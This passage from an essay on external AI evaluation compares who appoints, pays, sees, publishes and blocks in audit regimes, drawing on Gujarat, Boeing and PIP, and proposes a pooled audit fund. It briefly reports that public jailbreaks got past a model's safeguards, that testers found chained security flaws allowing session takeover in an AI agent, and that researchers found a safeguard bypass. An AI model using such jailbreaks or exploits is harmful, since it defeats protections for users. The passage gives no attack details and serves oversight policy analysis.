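The British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. In the institutes' joint report the following month, the American testers wrote that publicly known jailbreaks routinely got past the safeguards they tested. Anthropic's policy did not require stronger safeguards for a model that capable, and the institutes had no power to demand them. The tests gave the public accurate and useful information, but there is no sign that they affected the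 launch.

Government testers have had more effect when a developer wanted to fix what they found. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI, which had received early access to ChatGPT Agent, later found two security flaws in the released product. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Fixing a security flaw costs a company little, though, and leaving it open is embarrassing. A company would have much more reason to resist a finding that its flagship model was too dangerous to sell.

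Official testers can also miss flaws. They had tried to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the June order. Amazon's team could examine the product without being appointed because it was already on sale.

### When outside judgement helped

The cases differ most in who appointed the judge, who paid, what the judge could see, who could publish the findings and who could act on them.

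Who chose and paid the auditors mattered a great deal in Gujarat, where the same firms reported more truthfully once the plants stopped doing both. METR is a partial exception, because it criticised Anthropic even though Anthropic had chosen to let it in. But METR has its own funding and a reputation for frankness, and a developer that disliked its reviews could invite a more lenient evaluator next time.

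Access determined whether outside review was a real check at both Boeing and PIP. The FAA had authority over Boeing but not enough information, while TÜV Rheinland had access to a PIP factory and did not look closely enough. METR reached its most worrying conclusion about Anthropic's pace of research after examining the company most closely, although the models had also improved by then.

Publication matters less if the full findings go to someone who can act on them. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to a regulator that could shut a plant down, and plants cleaned up because the reports were accurate. In most countries AI evaluators have no such regulator, so publishing a finding is often their only way to influence a company that disagrees with them.

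The table applies these conditions to the three alternatives to self-certification.

| Condition | Auditors hired by the company | Home government | Multinational body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the judge | The developer, unless a regulator assigns the auditor | The state, though developers can decline voluntary tests | Member governments; the leading AI countries would probably want the most say |
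| Who pays | The developer, for now; a shared pool would be closer to the Gujarat reform | Taxpayers, unless developers lend staff and computing power | Member governments, so a few rich ones could gain influence |
| What the judge sees | Whatever the contract allows, from a finished report to almost everything an employee sees | Classified intelligence, plus whatever the developer shares or the law compels | Probably the least, because companies and governments guard their secrets; a body that certifies countries would not examine models |
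| Who may publish | The contract decides, and the developer may keep a right to redact | Officials, who can also classify the findings | The body, within its members' rules on secrecy |
| Who can block a release | Only the developer | The government, where it has the legal power | Nobody today; members would have to change their laws or sign a treaty |
| Closest precedent | Gujarat's old audits and PIP's certifier | The FAA and the 737 MAX | Foreign regulators that relied on the FAA's certificate, then grounded the plane before it did |

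Company-hired auditors do worst on the conditions that would be cheapest to change. Each of the six companies in the White House accord could pay $1 million a year, roughly the price of one of Brundage and colleagues' level 2 audits, into a pool that a neutral administrator would use to hire and assign auditors. The reform in Gujarat nearly doubled the audit fee, and doubling this one would still cost each company only $2 million a year. The companies could set this up without waiting for Congress, but each would have to accept an auditor it had not picked. They would also need more auditors, because random assignment achieves little when only two or three organisations can do the work.
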